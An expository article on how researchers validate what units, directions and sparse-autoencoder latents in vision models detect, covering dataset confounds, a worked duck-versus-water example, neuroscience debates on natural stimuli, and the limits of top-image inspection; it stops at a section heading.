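# Validating learned representations in vision models trained on large natural-image datasets

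## Why photographs make learned features hard to identify

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output from it, such as a class label or a score for how well a caption fits. In between, the network computes long lists of numbers. Each list is a *representation* of the image or part of it. Programmers do not decide what these numbers mean. A training algorithm adjusts the network over millions of photographs until its outputs improve, and researchers have to find out afterwards, by experiment, what a particular number tracks.

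A *unit* is any single number that a researcher reads from a representation. It can be one neuron, or one channel of a network that slides the same filter across the whole image. It can also be one entry in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a representation as a few active entries from a long learned list. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of the input as a unit, including weighted sums of many neurons.

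Researchers give units labels like "detects water" or "detects dog faces". The image property named in such a label is the *feature*, and the label is a hypothesis. Anyone with the network can compute a unit's value for a given image, but that value alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to dog faces. Researchers usually gather evidence for a label by running the network on a collection of images, called the *probe dataset*, and seeing where the unit's value is high. The probe dataset can differ from the one used to train the network. If the value is high on many pictures of dog faces and low on other images, the label "detects dog faces" seems reasonable.

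A unit that responds to pictures of dog faces may be responding to something else those pictures have in common. They show fur and two dark round spots side by side, often a collar or a sofa, and mostly an animal looking up at someone a meter or two away. A *confound* is a property that varies with the claimed feature and could explain the response instead. Validating a feature means showing, over a stated range of images, that the claimed property drives the unit and that its confounds do not.

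This work is easy to skip. Some researchers fit a classifier, known as a probe, to a representation to find a concept they chose beforehand. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that they are then prone to confirmation bias, because they assume the probe found the concept they were looking for. The paper says that no known earlier work had tested at length how to detect when a probe has found something else.

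### What varies together in a photograph

Objects in photographs tend to appear in characteristic places. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) criticized Caltech101, a collection of 9,144 pictures that was then the standard test of object recognition, because its backgrounds varied strongly with the category of object. If airplanes mostly appear against the sky, a unit that responds to sky does well as an airplane detector, and very few pictures show that it is responding to the sky rather than the airplane.

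People also compose their photographs, so the subject tends to sit near the middle of the frame, at a moderate size and seen from a familiar angle. They photograph cars from the front corner and plates of food from above. An object's size in the frame and its lighting also vary with the scene. For example, a horse in a field is usually farther from the camera than a cat on a bed, and beaches are brighter than restaurants. Pinto and colleagues add that ordinary photographs mix all these kinds of variation, so when a model does poorly on a set of pictures, nobody can tell which kind caused the errors.

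A photograph from the web may come with a caption or a class label, but rarely with the height of the camera, the distance to the subject or the angle of the sun. Researchers can sort photographs by the information that comes with them, but they can only hope that the unrecorded differences average out.

The way people assemble datasets adds further correlations. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists many sources of bias. Collectors take the top results of an image search because those are easy to get (availability bias). Photographers' habits of positioning, lighting and camera settings carry over into the data (capture bias). Two things can appear together in a dataset far more often than they should, as when every photograph of a woman shows her in a kitchen (correlation bias). Of the biases listed, the most important for interpreting units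 is negative set bias, a shortage of pictures that lack the object. The paper's example is a collection of sea pictures in which too few have no boat. Pictures of the sea without boats are needed to test whether a "boat" unit is actually responding to the sea.

Some confounds are invisible to a human looking at the images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the representations of 47 vision models to predict how each picture had been taken or processed. The predictions were most accurate for models such as CLIP, which learn by matching photographs with captions. From these models' representations of ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. To test for traces of the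 camera itself, the researchers blanked out 95% of each picture so that the classifiers could not rely on its content. Accuracy at identifying the camera's maker still exceeded 20% for every caption-matching model and 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces also affect which pictures a model represents as similar. When Ramos and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbors of a photograph in a version of CLIP, 70% came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). In DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions, the figure was 54%. So a unit that responds to something about phone cameras could in principle be mistaken for one that responds to the subjects people photograph with phones. Few researchers could check for this because most image datasets do not include camera metadata, and Ramos and colleagues had to collect two new datasets that do.

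A confound of this type seems to have misled a whole line of work. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell which of several large web collections a photograph came from. On three of the collections, the network was right 84.7% of the time, which looked like evidence that the collections differ in what they show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) pointed out that, in the same results, twenty human experts scored only 45.4% while a network with just 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. If the task depended on understanding content, it should not be easier for such a small network than for people. They attribute the result to image size. The collections differ in their typical resolution, and shrinking every picture to a common size leaves faint traces of the original size. Classifiers did well even on computer-generated patterns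 with no objects in them.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the photographs by their DINOv2 representations and found that the groups matched the source collections hardly better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the patterns without objects, because clustering is less sensitive than a trained classifier and could miss real differences in content.

### Ducks and water

Photographs can make it hard to tell two interpretations of a feature apart. In a hypothetical probe dataset of 10,000 photographs, 500 show ducks, 500 show water, and 475 of these show both. Only 50 photographs show one without the other, which leaves few cases for distinguishing a duck feature from a water feature.

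| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| **Duck** | 475 | 25 |
| **No duck** | 25 | 9,475 |

Now suppose that a unit fires on every photograph with water and on no others. A researcher who has noticed all the ducks wants to know how good a duck detector it is. Two numbers answer this. *Precision* is the share of the images on which the unit fires that really show a duck: 475 out of 500, or 0.95. *Recall* is the share of the duck images on which the unit fires: again 475 out of 500, or 0.95. The *F1* score combines them as

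F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Here it comes to 0.95. By most standards this is an excellent duck detector, and it does not respond to ducks.

(Some papers swap the two names. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's behavior, so their "recall" is what the last paragraph calls precision. F1 is the same either way.)

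F1 is a sensible measure that catches labels that are too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" gets an F1 of 1, while "dog" is too narrow and gets 0.8, and "animal" is too broad and gets 0.67. They also run two checks on 18 measures, making a correct label artificially too narrow or too broad to see whether the score drops. F1 is one of five that pass. But "duck" is a different property from "water" that happens to cover nearly the same pictures, rather than a narrower or broader version of it, and a score that counts pictures can only drop by as much as the coverage differs.

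The label "water" would get a perfect F1 of 1.0, so testing it would reveal the mistake, but only if somebody thinks to test it and the water labels are good. Suppose that the annotators overlook the water in one water picture out of ten, which is easy to do with a background. The unit then fires on 50 pictures that carry no water label, and the F1 for "water" falls to 0.947, below the score of the wrong label.

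Looking at the pictures does not help much either. Suppose the researcher draws nine at random from the 500 on which the unit fires. Each has a 95% chance of showing a duck, so the probability that all nine do is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The researcher would need to look at nearly 60 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one without a duck. One exception in 60 is easy to dismiss as noise, since real units are rarely perfect detectors of anything.

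Only 50 of the 10,000 photographs (0.5%) distinguish the two readings. Of these, 25 show ducks out of water and 25 show water without ducks. The duck reading is wrong on all 50 but right on the other 9,950, which make up most of what the researcher sees.

### A model that passed on photographs and failed on cars and planes

Pinto and colleagues showed how misleading a good score on photographs can be. They built what neuroscientists would call a null model, a baseline to beat, and expected it to be bad at recognizing objects. The model turned each picture gray, passed it through 96 fixed edge filters (16 orientations at six levels of fineness), evened out the contrast and fed the result to a linear classifier. It roughly imitates V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, and has no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, orientation or size.

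On Caltech101, which has 102 categories and a chance level below 1%, the filter-based model scored 61% with 15 training pictures per category and 67% with 30, matching or beating the best published systems at the time. The same kind of classifier reached only 16% and 17% on raw gray pixels, so the filters did improve accuracy.

Either the field had overlooked a very good model or the test was poor. To find out, Pinto and colleagues made a test that looks much easier. It had two categories, cars and planes, with a handful of objects in each, rendered from 3-D models so that the researchers could control position, size and pose. The null model did well when these varied little, but its accuracy fell toward chance (50%) as the variation increased. At one of the middle levels of variation, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,530 images per category raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage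 points.

The experiment does not reveal which regularities in Caltech101 the filters exploited. They could have been the backgrounds, the standard poses or the centered framing, and the photographs offer no way to separate these. The filters and the dataset are also tiny by current standards, so the results don't measure how a modern network would perform. They still show that a high score on varied, realistic photographs does not guarantee a representation that tolerates changes of position and pose. A null model also remains useful for modern networks. Before crediting a unit with detecting ducks, it makes sense to check how well something much simpler, like blue in the lower half of the picture, would have scored on the same images.

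### The dispute over natural stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already had a similar debate about whether to study vision with natural images or simple artificial ones. To learn what makes a neuron in an animal's visual system fire, they record from it while showing the animal different stimuli. For decades these were mostly bars, spots and gratings, but by the early 2000s a growing number of laboratories preferred photographs and film. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published an essay on each side of the debate.

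Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued against using photographs as stimuli, mainly in reverse correlation. This method works much like collecting the images on which a unit fires. The experimenter shows a long random sequence of stimuli, picks out those that came just before a neuron spiked, and looks for what they share, for example by averaging them. If every part of the stimulus varies independently, the parts that are irrelevant to the neuron average out. The parts of a photograph do not vary independently, so a pattern may appear in the average because the neuron responds to it or because it tends to accompany another pattern that the neuron responds to.

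Suppose that a neuron or unit sums its inputs with weights *w*. Multiplying its response by the stimulus and averaging over many stimuli gives *Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and have unit variance, *C* is the identity matrix and the procedure returns *w*. In the example, ducks and water have a correlation of 0.947 across the 10,000 photographs. With both inputs rescaled to unit variance, the unit's true weights are 0 for duck and 1 for water, but the procedure returns 0.947 and 1. The unit therefore appears to weight ducks almost as heavily as water.

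Multiplying by the inverse of *C* can undo this. If the responses are noisy, however, a correlation of 0.947 makes the variance of the estimated weights nearly ten times as large as it would be for independent properties, so the researcher needs nearly ten times as many pictures to estimate the weights as precisely. The correction also covers only the properties that the researcher measured and entered in the table, and it is valid only if the unit adds up its inputs. Rust and Movshon emphasize this last limitation most. They argue that the correction is straightforward for a simple system, but that for one of unknown design, the experimenter has to assume the form of the computation in order to find out what the system computes.

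Rust and Movshon also objected that when a model predicts responses to photographs badly, more photographs cannot show why. The neuron might have an undiscovered property, or the fitted model might leave out a well-known one, such as the way neurons become less sensitive when contrast is high. They therefore proposed that scientists use artificial stimuli to build models and natural scenes to test them. They pointed out that all five major refinements to the textbook account of V1 had come from artificial stimuli.

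Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, replied in defense of natural stimuli that the aim is to understand how the brain processes what animals actually see. Most existing ideas came from simple stimuli, and they doubted that these were enough. An experiment by Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, supported their view. The team recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats and identified each neuron's preferred pattern. They then measured how strongly the neuron responded to that pattern inside natural images and inside random ones. All 14 "complex" cells tested, which respond to an edge whether it runs from light to dark or from dark to light, responded markedly more strongly in natural images. "Simple" cells, whose response depends on the edge's direction, showed no difference. An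 experimenter who used only random images would therefore have underestimated how strongly complex cells respond to their preferred patterns.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to do without photographs, but less of one for Rust and Movshon than it first appears, because Felsen and colleagues needed artificial stimuli to get their result. They built each random image to match a natural one in overall contrast and in the contrast of the preferred pattern. Without that matching, a stronger response to photographs could simply have meant that photographs contain more of the pattern.

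*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues to which Dan and Rust both contributed, further supports the case for natural images. Models fit to one class of stimulus predict responses to that class better than to others, and the best models of V1 explained only about 40% of the explainable variance in responses to natural scenes. The two sides disagreed about whether the missing 60% reflects unknown mechanisms or known ones that the models omit.

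Later results are mixed. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, tested a model of human vision that fitted people's ratings of a large set of distorted photographs. The model got a basic effect wrong: how much one pattern hides another that is finer or coarser. The photographs contained too few clear cases of this effect to constrain the model. A few artificial patterns exposed the fault, and the repaired model still did well on the photographs. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a network that learned only from responses to natural movies but reproduced the known responses to moving bars and flickering spots. Natural stimuli can therefore be enough to build a good model, though in this case it took artificial stimuli to confirm that they were.

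The two sides were closer on how to begin. Rust and Movshon conceded that natural stimuli are fine for exploration, and may be the only way to start with neurons that have complex properties and unknown wiring. The reason, according to Victor (2026) in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, is that a neuron deep in the visual system may respond to a very small fraction of all possible images. Random noise will practically never produce one of these images, whereas natural images are a quick way to find some.

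The same is true of units in the later layers of a vision model. Nobody would find a dog-face unit with gratings, and photographs are a good way to arrive at the guess "dog faces". But agreement from more photographs of the same kind does not establish that guess. Researchers who study networks have less excuse for stopping there than neuroscientists do. An animal can only be shown so many stimuli before the recording ends, while a network can process as many images as researchers make and gives the same response to the same image each time.

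### Why more photographs are not enough

Collecting more photographs in the same way would not help distinguish the water unit from a duck detector. If the researcher collected a million instead of 10,000, 50,000 would show ducks, 50,000 would show water and 47,500 would show both, so the water unit's F1 as a duck detector would still be 0.95. A larger sample reduces random error, but this error is systematic because it comes from where ducks live and how people photograph them.

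Goldman and Tsotsos give a general form of the point. They consider estimating a model's accuracy over a whole population of *N* images from a sample of *n*. The expected squared error is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance across the population and ρ is the correlation between an image's being in the sample and the model's being right about it. Under random sampling ρ is zero on average and the error shrinks with *n* in the familiar way. If the method of collection favors easy images even slightly, ρ stays put, and the error remains large until the sample takes in a good part of the population. With ρ at 0.1, a sample of *half of all the images in the population* is about as informative as 100 images drawn at random. The identity holds for any average over images, including the share of duck pictures on which a unit fires. The value 0.1 is only an illustration,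 and Goldman and Tsotsos stress that nobody can compute ρ from the sample itself. That is bad news too, since it means a dataset cannot certify its own fairness.

Training on more photographs does not reliably stop a model from associating objects with their usual backgrounds either. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on different backgrounds. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly over water and 70.1% over land. Another model, trained on only 12 million images, depended less on the background, but it also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a similar drop for CLIP on real photographs of animals outside their usual habitat. But *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based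 Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the link between bird and background in the Waterbirds training set. The paper could not explain this result and dropped the test as uninformative.

Larger collections do have one clear advantage, because they contain more exceptions. Of the million photographs, 5,000 show ducks without water or water without ducks, compared with 50 in the smaller collection. Examined separately, these are plenty to determine whether a feature responds to ducks or to water, but they make no difference if they stay mixed in with the other 995,000. Finding them requires labels for both ducks and water, so someone must already have suspected water.

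Deliberately looking for exceptions takes far fewer photographs. Suppose 475 photographs of ducks on dry grass are added to the original 10,000. The water unit does not activate on any of them, so its recall for ducks drops from 0.95 to 0.49 and its F1 as a duck detector drops to 0.64, while its F1 as a water detector stays at 1.0. Adding 990,000 photographs collected in the usual way had not changed the duck score.

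## Choosing what to test and stating the claim

"Detects ducks" can mean several things, and evidence against one meaning may not be evidence against another. The water unit was on for 95% of the ducks in the original 10,000 photographs, and the ducks on dry grass do not change that. Anyone who claimed only this was right, and could keep using the unit to find ducks in similar collections.

### Four claims behind one label

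An *association* claim is that the unit's value correlates with a property across a stated set of images. A *response* claim is that the value changes when only that property of the image changes. An *invariance* claim is that the unit keeps responding to the property while something else, such as viewpoint or background, varies over a stated range. A *use* claim is that the model's output depends on the unit in the way the label suggests.

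| Claim | For a "duck" unit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The unit is high on duck pictures in this dataset and low on the rest | A fresh random sample from the same source where this fails |
| Response | Adding a duck to a picture raises the unit's value | Pairs that differ only in the duck, with no change in the unit |
| Invariance | The value stays high for ducks seen from any side, on any ground | A plainly visible duck, within the stated range, that leaves the unit low |
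| Use | The model's "duck" score depends on the unit's detecting ducks | Changing the unit's value leaves the score alone, or moves it in a way the label does not predict |

For ducks, the association claim is true of the water unit, but the response claim is false. A unit that fires for ducks only when they are in profile on a pond could pass a response test that uses only pond images, but the invariance claim would be false.

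Claims about use are easier to get wrong. Suppose a model learned from photographs in which ducks usually appear with water, so its "duck" score depends heavily on a unit that detects water. Setting that unit to zero lowers the score, but this doesn't show that the unit detects ducks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance (changing a component changes the behavior) from causal role (what the component computes). They advise researchers to state the role first and work out which quantities should change and which should not. Here, zeroing a real duck detector should lower the score for ducks on grass as well as on ponds. Zeroing the water unit should not change the score for ducks on grass, because the unit is already off.

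A model can also represent something without using it. Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on language models, therefore treats a selectively firing unit as a candidate until someone has tested its causal effect. When researchers disable one component of a network, later components can partly make up for the loss, so an unchanged output is evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't use that component.

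*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence on all four claims for a family of "curve detectors" in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The ImageNet photographs that most excite these units show curves. On synthetic images with varied backgrounds, the units fire for curves near one orientation but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started, so the units are not invariant to rotation. Units for circles and spirals in the following layers take the curve units as input, so the network uses them, at least internally. Olah and colleagues concede that some other, rare stimulus might also excite these units.

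### Neurons, directions and latents

All four claims depend on a choice of unit, and that choice can be wrong. Neurons are a natural first choice because the network is already divided into them, but a neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues synthesized images that excite it and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share. The description "cat faces" would pass a response test on this neuron but still describe it poorly.

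A *direction* is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* recounts that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random directions. But other studies found single neurons that had a clear meaning and changed the model's behavior when manipulated. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should also treat the choice of what to test, such as a neuron or a direction, as a hypothesis.

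The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small artificial networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features and a layer of only two numbers. The features, which we can call wheels, whiskers and waves, have directions 120 degrees apart. An image with only wheels, at strength 1, gives a reading of 1 along the wheel direction and −½ along each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct strength for every feature. If wheels and whiskers both appear at strength 1, the reading for each is only ½. If all three appear at equal strength, they cancel, and the layer has the same values as for an image with none of them.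 Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other, so a researcher who tests the right directions gets two units that each respond to only one feature. Under superposition, even the right direction picks up some interference from other features, so a correctly labeled unit may still respond weakly to unrelated images.

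One way to deal with a polysemantic neuron is to split it according to its inputs. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) collects the image regions that excite a neuron most and computes how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response. If the neuron fires for dogs, violins and oceans, different earlier units should be responsible in each case, and the contributions should fall into three clusters. DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. The subunits' values add up exactly to the original neuron's value, so the model's computation stays the same. A much more common approach is to learn a new set of units for the whole layer.

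### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a representation *e* into a list *z*, whose entries are its *latents*. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the standard form:

1. The encoder computes *z* = σ(*W*_enc(*e* − *b*) + *b*_enc). It subtracts a typical representation *b*, takes one weighted sum per latent, and adds an offset for each latent.
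2. The function σ enforces sparsity. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the *K* largest values and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder computes *ê* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*. Each latent has its own direction, and *ê* adds up the directions of the active latents, scaled by their values.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error ‖*e* − *ê*‖², averaged over a large number of representations.

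Other SAEs replace the TopK rule with a penalty on the total size of *z*. In either case, the researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used 24,576 latents for one version of CLIP, with about 30 active at a time. This is 32 times as many latents as there are numbers in the representation.

TopK keeps only the *K* largest values, so a latent that responds to an image can still output zero. Suppose *K* is 2 and four latents reach 3.1, 2.4, 0.9 and 0.2 before the cut. The latent at 0.9 is set to zero, but it would keep that value in an image where at most one other latent exceeded 0.9. Its output therefore depends partly on the other latents' values, which matters for any claim about its response with all else fixed.

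The reconstruction is also imperfect. The SAEs that Ro and colleagues trained on three versions of CLIP left 10–18% of the variance in the representations unexplained. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) fed another SAE's reconstructions back into CLIP, and its accuracy at classifying images fell by 1–2%. They avoid this loss by building sparsity into CLIP's training, and their sparse model matches an ordinary one on average. That helps someone choosing a model to train, but not someone studying the units of an existing model.

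### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents in an SAE affects what each one responds to. A small SAE may have one latent for wheels, while a larger one may have separate latents for car, bicycle and cart wheels and none for wheels in general. This is called *feature splitting*. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) analyzes an idealized version in which the new latents share the old one's direction and divide its images among them, so their values add up to the original value. If the three kinds of wheel are equally common, each new latent has perfect precision as a wheel detector but a recall of only one third, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A researcher testing latents one at a time could conclude that the model has no wheel feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the model's behavior may depend on the general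 category rather than the narrower ones.

*Feature absorption* leaves holes in a general latent. Imagine one latent for birds and another for penguins. A picture of a penguin should activate both, with a combined contribution of

*h*_bird *d*_bird + *h*_penguin *d*_penguin,

where each *h* is a latent's value and each *d* its direction. If the bird value on penguins is always *c* times the penguin value, this equals *h*_penguin(*c d*_bird + *d*_penguin). A single latent with the combined direction can do the work of two. The reconstruction is the same and one fewer latent is active, so the sparsity rule favors a "bird" latent that fires for every bird except penguins. Someone who tests it on penguins may decide that the model doesn't treat them as birds, when the fault lies in the SAE. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a check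 from work on language models: take the cases that the main latent misses but a trained classifier gets right, and look for another active latent whose direction closely matches the classifier's.

Sparsity can also merge separate features that often occur together, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation* notes. Of the 525 photographs in the earlier example that show a duck or water, 475 show both. A single latent for "duck on water" would mean one fewer active latent on each of those 475. That latent would encode the correlation in the photographs, so neither "duck" nor "water" would be the right label for it.

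### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

The two bird dictionaries reconstruct every image equally well, but only one has a latent that matches what people mean by "bird". The training objective rewards small errors and few active latents, which many dictionaries can achieve, and it makes no reference to human concepts. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different individual latents that still occupy the same broader subspaces.

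Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in all 27 combinations. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model guess each latent's concept from captions of image patches and then predict the latent's values on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. One SAE explained 95% of the variance but scored only 0.02, so good reconstruction does not guarantee a high interpretability score. A low score does not prove that the latents are meaningless, because it could partly reflect poor captions, as the researchers acknowledge.

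A high interpretability score is not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Comparing latents with human concepts more directly requires human judgments or, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), often images in which a single attribute has changed.

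### Whole-image and patch-level units

A vision transformer, the design behind CLIP and DINOv2, cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches has 196 patch vectors. Most of these models also compute a vector for the whole image. Researchers can train an SAE on either kind of vector, and the choice affects what they can claim.

A whole-image latent can support the claim that a picture contains a duck, but not a claim about where the duck is. A patch-level latent gives 196 values per picture, which the researcher has to combine before comparing them with image labels. If a duck covers four patches and the latent is 5 on each of them and 0 elsewhere, the maximum over patches is 5 and the average is about 0.1. Using the maximum makes the claim about whether a duck appears anywhere, while using the average makes it also about how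 much of the picture the duck fills.

Patch-level units can still be confounded, because an operation called attention mixes information from other patches into each patch's vector in every layer of a transformer. A latent that fires on the duck and not on the pond may therefore still be detecting water.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a CLIP latent they labeled "Despair" whose highest value fell on a patch of background floor. They used an attribution map, which shows how much each region contributed to the latent's value, and traced the response to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The latent fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. They then inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a latent fired and where the evidence lay were rare in early layers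 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Deciding what counts as a mismatch is subjective, but a second test did not rely on visual inspection. Starting from a blank image, they put patches back one at a time. The latents recovered faster when they started with the patches with the highest attribution than when they started with those where the latent had fired most.

### Metonymy: parts that carry the whole object

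Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem within a single object in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They asked whether the vectors over a bird's wing describe the wing or the whole bird. They borrow the term "metonymy" from the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it.

They divided photographs of birds and faces into parts and trained a linear classifier on each part to predict attributes of every part, such as bill color. *Part specificity* is the accuracy from the correct part minus the average accuracy from the others, measured as mean average precision (out of 100 here). The difference should be large if vectors stay local, but it could also be small because attributes of different parts are correlated. Birds with dark heads, for example, may tend to have dark wings. To separate this effect from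 leakage between parts, the researchers compared two procedures on the same pictures. In late masking, the model processes the whole image and the researchers then average the vectors inside one part. In early masking, they block attention between parts from the first layer on, which prevents information from leaking between parts but preserves the natural correlations.

| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
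|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 26.6 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| CLIP | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 27.2 |

With late masking, the wrong part of a face predicts an attribute almost as well as the right part. Early masking raised specificity in all seven models that allowed the comparison, by a factor of 4 to 15 on faces and 1.2 to 3.7 on birds. The wrong part may predict an attribute partly because attributes occur together in the images. The smaller increase for birds fits this explanation, since a bird's colors occur together more than hats and smiles do.

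On chest X-rays, the team checked whether the part of the image that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, a model built for chest X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking, even though any overlap counted.

Some of the gap may also come from the readout, because late masking averages patch vectors while early masking reads a summary vector restricted to the part. The study concerns whole vectors, so although a classifier can find the head in a wing's vector, any particular latent on the wing may not depend on the head.

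### The information scope of CLIP latents

Ro and colleagues note that an individual "dog" latent might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond to a patch of fur. They call the area from which a latent gathers evidence its *information scope*, and estimate it by shifting the picture slightly.

For each latent, the researchers take the five images that activate it most and cut two crops from each, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches where the crops overlap are identical, so the crops differ only in the position of those patches in the frame and in a strip along the edges. The researchers compare the latent's two activation maps over the overlap using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one map into the other. The average distance, scaled by the size of the grid, is the Contextual Dependency Score. The score is low when the latent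 stays on the same content and high when its activity jumps elsewhere.

Most latents scored low, but a separate group scored high. This group made up 29% of latents in one version of CLIP, 15% in a second and 32% in a third. The researchers chose each model's cutoff from the shape of its score distribution, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The high-scoring latents were most active on *outlier tokens*, which are patches with unusually large vectors. These patches often lie in plain background, and earlier work had linked them to information about the whole image. Scores divided similarly in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III, a classifier trained on labeled images.

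The two groups also carry different information. In the smallest CLIP model, removing the low-scoring group reduced a linear classifier's score for outlining objects from 25.9 to 11.7, and ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%. Removing the high-scoring group slightly improved both. The low-scoring group is more than twice as large, which may explain part of the difference. In the highest-resolution CLIP model, however, removing the low-scoring group raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%.

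A high score is good evidence that a latent depends on context, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the crops share 169 of 196 patches, or 86% of the picture. If a latent fires on a duck's head only when there is water below, each crop would probably include both the head and the water, so the latent would still fire on the head and score as local. Ruling this out would require two images of the same duck in different settings.

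### Writing the claim down

These choices belong in the claim, because changing any of them can change the result. For a hypothetical water latent, it might read:

*In outdoor daylight photographs, the highest value of latent 4,021 over the 196 patches is above 2 when open water fills at least a tenth of the picture, and below 2 when there is no water, whatever animals or boats are present. The latent comes from a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents and K = 30, trained on the last layer of this version of CLIP.*

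An image of a duck on dry grass that raised the latent above 2 would refute this claim, as would an image of an empty lake that left it at zero. The claim doesn't cover dark scenes or whether CLIP uses the latent, so neither a night scene nor a finding that removing the latent leaves CLIP's output unchanged would refute it.

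## Reading a feature from the images that activate it

A claim like the one about latent 4,021 usually starts with a researcher looking at pictures. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the probe dataset through the model and record the unit's values.
2. If the unit has a value at each position in the image, reduce these to one number per image, usually the average or the maximum.
3. Sort the images by this number and display the highest, often nine of them, with heatmaps of where the unit is active.
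4. Look for something the pictures share and write it down as a hypothesis.

The pictures in step 3 are the unit's *top images*. Whole pictures may not help much in interpreting a unit in an early layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that early SAE latents often fire on only one or a few patches of an image, so it shows the top patches instead.

The procedure is fast, but it is too easy to find a description that fits nine pictures. Suppose a researcher could think of 1,000 descriptions, each true of half the images in the dataset and none related to the unit. Each has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting all nine top images, so about two of them will. Each of those two has only a 1 in 512 chance of also fitting nine new images. Researchers should therefore hold some images back before they look at the rest. For every unit they tested in *Scale Alone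 Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) drew the explanatory pictures from the 180 images that activated it most strongly and the test pictures from the next 20.

Holding images back guards against accidents but not against confounds, since most of the held-back ducks would be on water too.

### Below the top of the range

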